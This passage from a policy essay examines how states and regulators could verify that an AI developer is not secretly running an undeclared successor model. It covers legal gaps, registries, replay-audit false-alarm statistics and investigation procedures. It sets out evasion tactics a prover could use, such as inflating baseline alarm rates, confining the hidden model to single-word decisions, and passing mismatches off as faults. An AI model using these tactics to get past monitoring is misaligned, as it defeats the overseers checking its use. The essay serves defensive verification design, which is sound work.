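| Law or pledge | Must the developer identify M3? | Must it record M3's lineage? | Who would check independently? |
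|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | Nobody |
| New York, from 2027 | No | No | Nobody |
| Illinois | No | No | An auditor from 2028, but only for compliance with the act |
| EU AI Act | Only if M3 counts as being on the market | In outline, on the same condition | The Commission, if it chooses to |
| White House accord | No | No | An outside auditor, but only of safety controls |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the terms of access | Depends on the terms of access | The evaluators, within those terms |

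The fines are small and would hardly deter a company that expected M3 to put it ahead of its competitors. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's limit is $3 million for repeat violations.

### Who would hold the registry

A registry of hashes doesn't need a trusted keeper if both sides hold a copy. But someone still has to decide which models belong in it, choose the checks, and judge the failures.

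Within one country, a regulator could do the checking and forbid customers from using unregistered models. That would put pressure on a developer that sells its models, but not on one whose research staff are its only users.

Proposals for checks between states give most of the work to the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, relying heavily on chip tracking. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online national security publication, instead describes a jointly governed secretariat. Laboratories and cloud companies would have to keep tamper-evident records under their own national laws. The secretariat would compare reports of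 chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested a violation. It could also draw on the sources of evidence listed in the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which include human-led audits and whistleblowers.

Plan A is a scenario in *AI 2040*, by the research group AI Futures Project, which presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each has to be sure that the other isn't training models beyond what the agreement allows. To check this, the group's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* suggests chip tracking, on-chip mechanisms and an international chip registry.

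Under the plan that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarizes, chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Data centers that train AI would list basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and someone would have to be able to prove that these centers run the code they claim to run. Eventually, either country could halt the chips at any time.

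These rules would suit large training runs better than a light fine-tune. M3's training would be a tiny entry in a database of run sizes, if it appeared at all. A proof about code would also have to cover the weights, because M2 and M3 can run on the same code. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges a related weakness, reporting "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and differing intuitions within the team.

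The United States and China have a dialogue on AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. As part of that preparation, the two governments would have to agree on what to do when a check fails.

### One false alarm a day

If the audit environment replays 10,000 outputs a day and an honest output fails one time in 10,000, an honest facility will cause one false alarm a day on average. By chance alone, it will cause three or more on about 8 percent of days, so one such day is weak evidence of a violation.

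The facility in the earlier examples handles 100 million requests a day. If M3 wrote 10,000 of the answers each day, an average of one would land in the daily sample, doubling the alarms to about 60 every 30 days. The parties could agree that more than 45 alarms in a 30-day period would trigger a wider investigation. An honest facility would exceed that limit by chance about once in 20 years, while a facility using M3 this heavily would exceed it in 97 percent of periods.

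This rule would miss rare use. If M3 wrote only 500 answers a day, a 30-day period would produce about 30 false alarms and 1.5 real ones. The total would look normal, and only about one alarm in 20 would be real.

A prover could also inflate the normal rate of false alarms. If it kept careless logs while the parties were measuring that rate, they might accept three a day as normal. The prover could then tidy its logs so that false alarms fell to one a day, which would let it hide two real mismatches a day, or about 20,000 answers from M3. The verifier should therefore study what caused the early alarms before accepting their rate as normal.

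### Finding the cause

The pattern of a mismatch gives some clues to its cause. If a bit flips during one calculation, the server may write one wrong token. The audit environment scores each later token given the recorded text before it, so the rest of the answer should match. A flipped bit in the stored weights can cause repeated errors, but only on one machine and only until someone reloads the model. If the prover logged the wrong temperature, many answers from the same server would probably fail to match, but they would match once someone supplied the right value.

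M3 would leave mismatches throughout its answers, and correcting the settings wouldn't remove them. If it chose the same token as M2 95 percent of the time, a 200-token answer would contain about ten mismatches. If mismatches occur independently, the chance of finding at most one is about 1 in 2,500. But a prover could let M2 write the text and use M3 only to choose between two experiments. If that choice came down to a single word, the mismatch would look just like one caused by a flipped bit. Investigators should therefore check whether isolated mismatches fall on important decisions more often than chance would explain.

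Cankaya does not specify the steps of an investigation, but the tools in his design suggest a workable order. The clusters would first repeat the failed replay to rule out a fault in the test equipment. The prover would then open other records from the same machine, and the audit environment would report only how many of them failed.

Next, the prover would have to offer an explanation that the verifier could test. It might claim that one server used a temperature of 1.1 from two to five o'clock while its log said 1.0. The verifier would then choose more records from those three hours and from the hours around them. If the claim is true, the records from those three hours should match at 1.1, and the rest should match at the logged 1.0. Because the prover has to commit to its explanation before it knows which records the verifier will choose, it can't easily invent an excuse for one bad answer.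 A missing record should count as a failure, because otherwise the prover could delete whatever it couldn't explain.

If no explanation accounted for the failed check, inspectors could examine the machine, read its error logs and run a challenge to test what its memory holds. Arms-control agreements often use managed access at this stage, letting inspectors see what they need while the host covers unrelated secrets. Interviews and research records would come last, because they reveal the most.

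The parties should also agree beforehand on the consequences of a failed check, as War on the Rocks recommends. An unexplained mismatch might lead to more sampling, several mismatches on one machine might lead to wiping it, and proof of an undeclared successor might lead to suspending the agreement. Under Plan A, a state could halt the other side's chips at any time. That power would be useful against a proven violation, but using it over a single mismatch could shut down an honest facility because of a hardware fault.

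### When a violation passes for a fault

Good evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan but argues that it is more likely to fail because of people's conduct than because of its technology. In a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, the same critic warns that even when the evidence appears, the people in charge can explain it away.

Both governments might understandably find it easier to call a mismatch a logging error. An accusation could end an agreement they value. The accusing state may have unexplained mismatches of its own, and the strongest evidence may be confined to the audit environment, where the public can't see it.

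A milder version of the problem arises in domestic law. California law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is fair to a company whose software recorded the wrong model, but a company that hid M3 might claim the same mistake. A regulator would need the underlying records to tell the two cases apart.

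One remedy is to count only the alarms that remain unexplained after investigators test the prover's explanations. Suppose investigators can trace 90 percent of false alarms to a definite cause. An honest facility would then end the year with about 36 unexplained alarms. If M3 wrote 500 answers a day and none of its mismatches passed as faults, the total would be about 55, roughly three standard deviations higher. Careful tracing could expose rare use that a monthly count of all alarms would miss, though it would take most of a year.

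### Assurance against secrecy

The verifier learns something about the facility from every extra record that helps explain an alarm. If the prover had to open 100 more recorded exchanges for each of the 365 yearly alarms, the audit environment would process 36,500 extra exchanges a year. A verifier that wanted secrets would have a reason to keep alarms unresolved, and a prover with something to hide could refuse to open more records and claim it was protecting itself from spying.

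A War on the Rocks article compares the problem with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites, which would also have created opportunities for espionage. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

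The article draws on research by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are fairly easy to verify because they are large, fixed and unlike anything else. Biological weapons are much harder, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. An AI data center falls in between because it is large and uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military.

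Better analysis makes the conflict worse in one respect, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking reports. A series of attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Even a registry of salted hashes shows how often new models appear. The prover also has to consider what future software might extract from data the verifier stores today.

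The article therefore calls for "filterable" verification, in which the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected party can check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, it is still a conjecture that this is possible against a determined state.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful. A human inspector sees and remembers more than the inspection requires. Both sides can instead examine a program beforehand, then run it on private data so that it releases only the agreed result. A pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic did this with private data from more than one organization. The verifier can also keep its test questions secret, which stops the prover from training a model just to pass them. Zero-knowledge systems such as FlashProve also let a verifier check a claim without seeing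 the weights.

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it against a major power might be foolhardy. For rival states, he returns to the Oxford report's idea of a separate data center that both sides have checked. The prover would commit to its data as it works and later bring the data there. The verifier's programs would then run on the data and release only their results. This would require the prover's most valuable data to leave the prover's own building, which Cankaya's design avoids.

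Privacy-preserving checks would protect the contents of a record fairly well, and they could make routine replays much easier to accept. They are less effective at hiding the timing and number of checks, although fixed schedules and dummy entries might help. They work best for questions that the parties can write down in advance, such as whether M2 produced a given answer. An investigator facing an unexplained mismatch may not know the right question until she has seen the machine, its logs and the people who run it.
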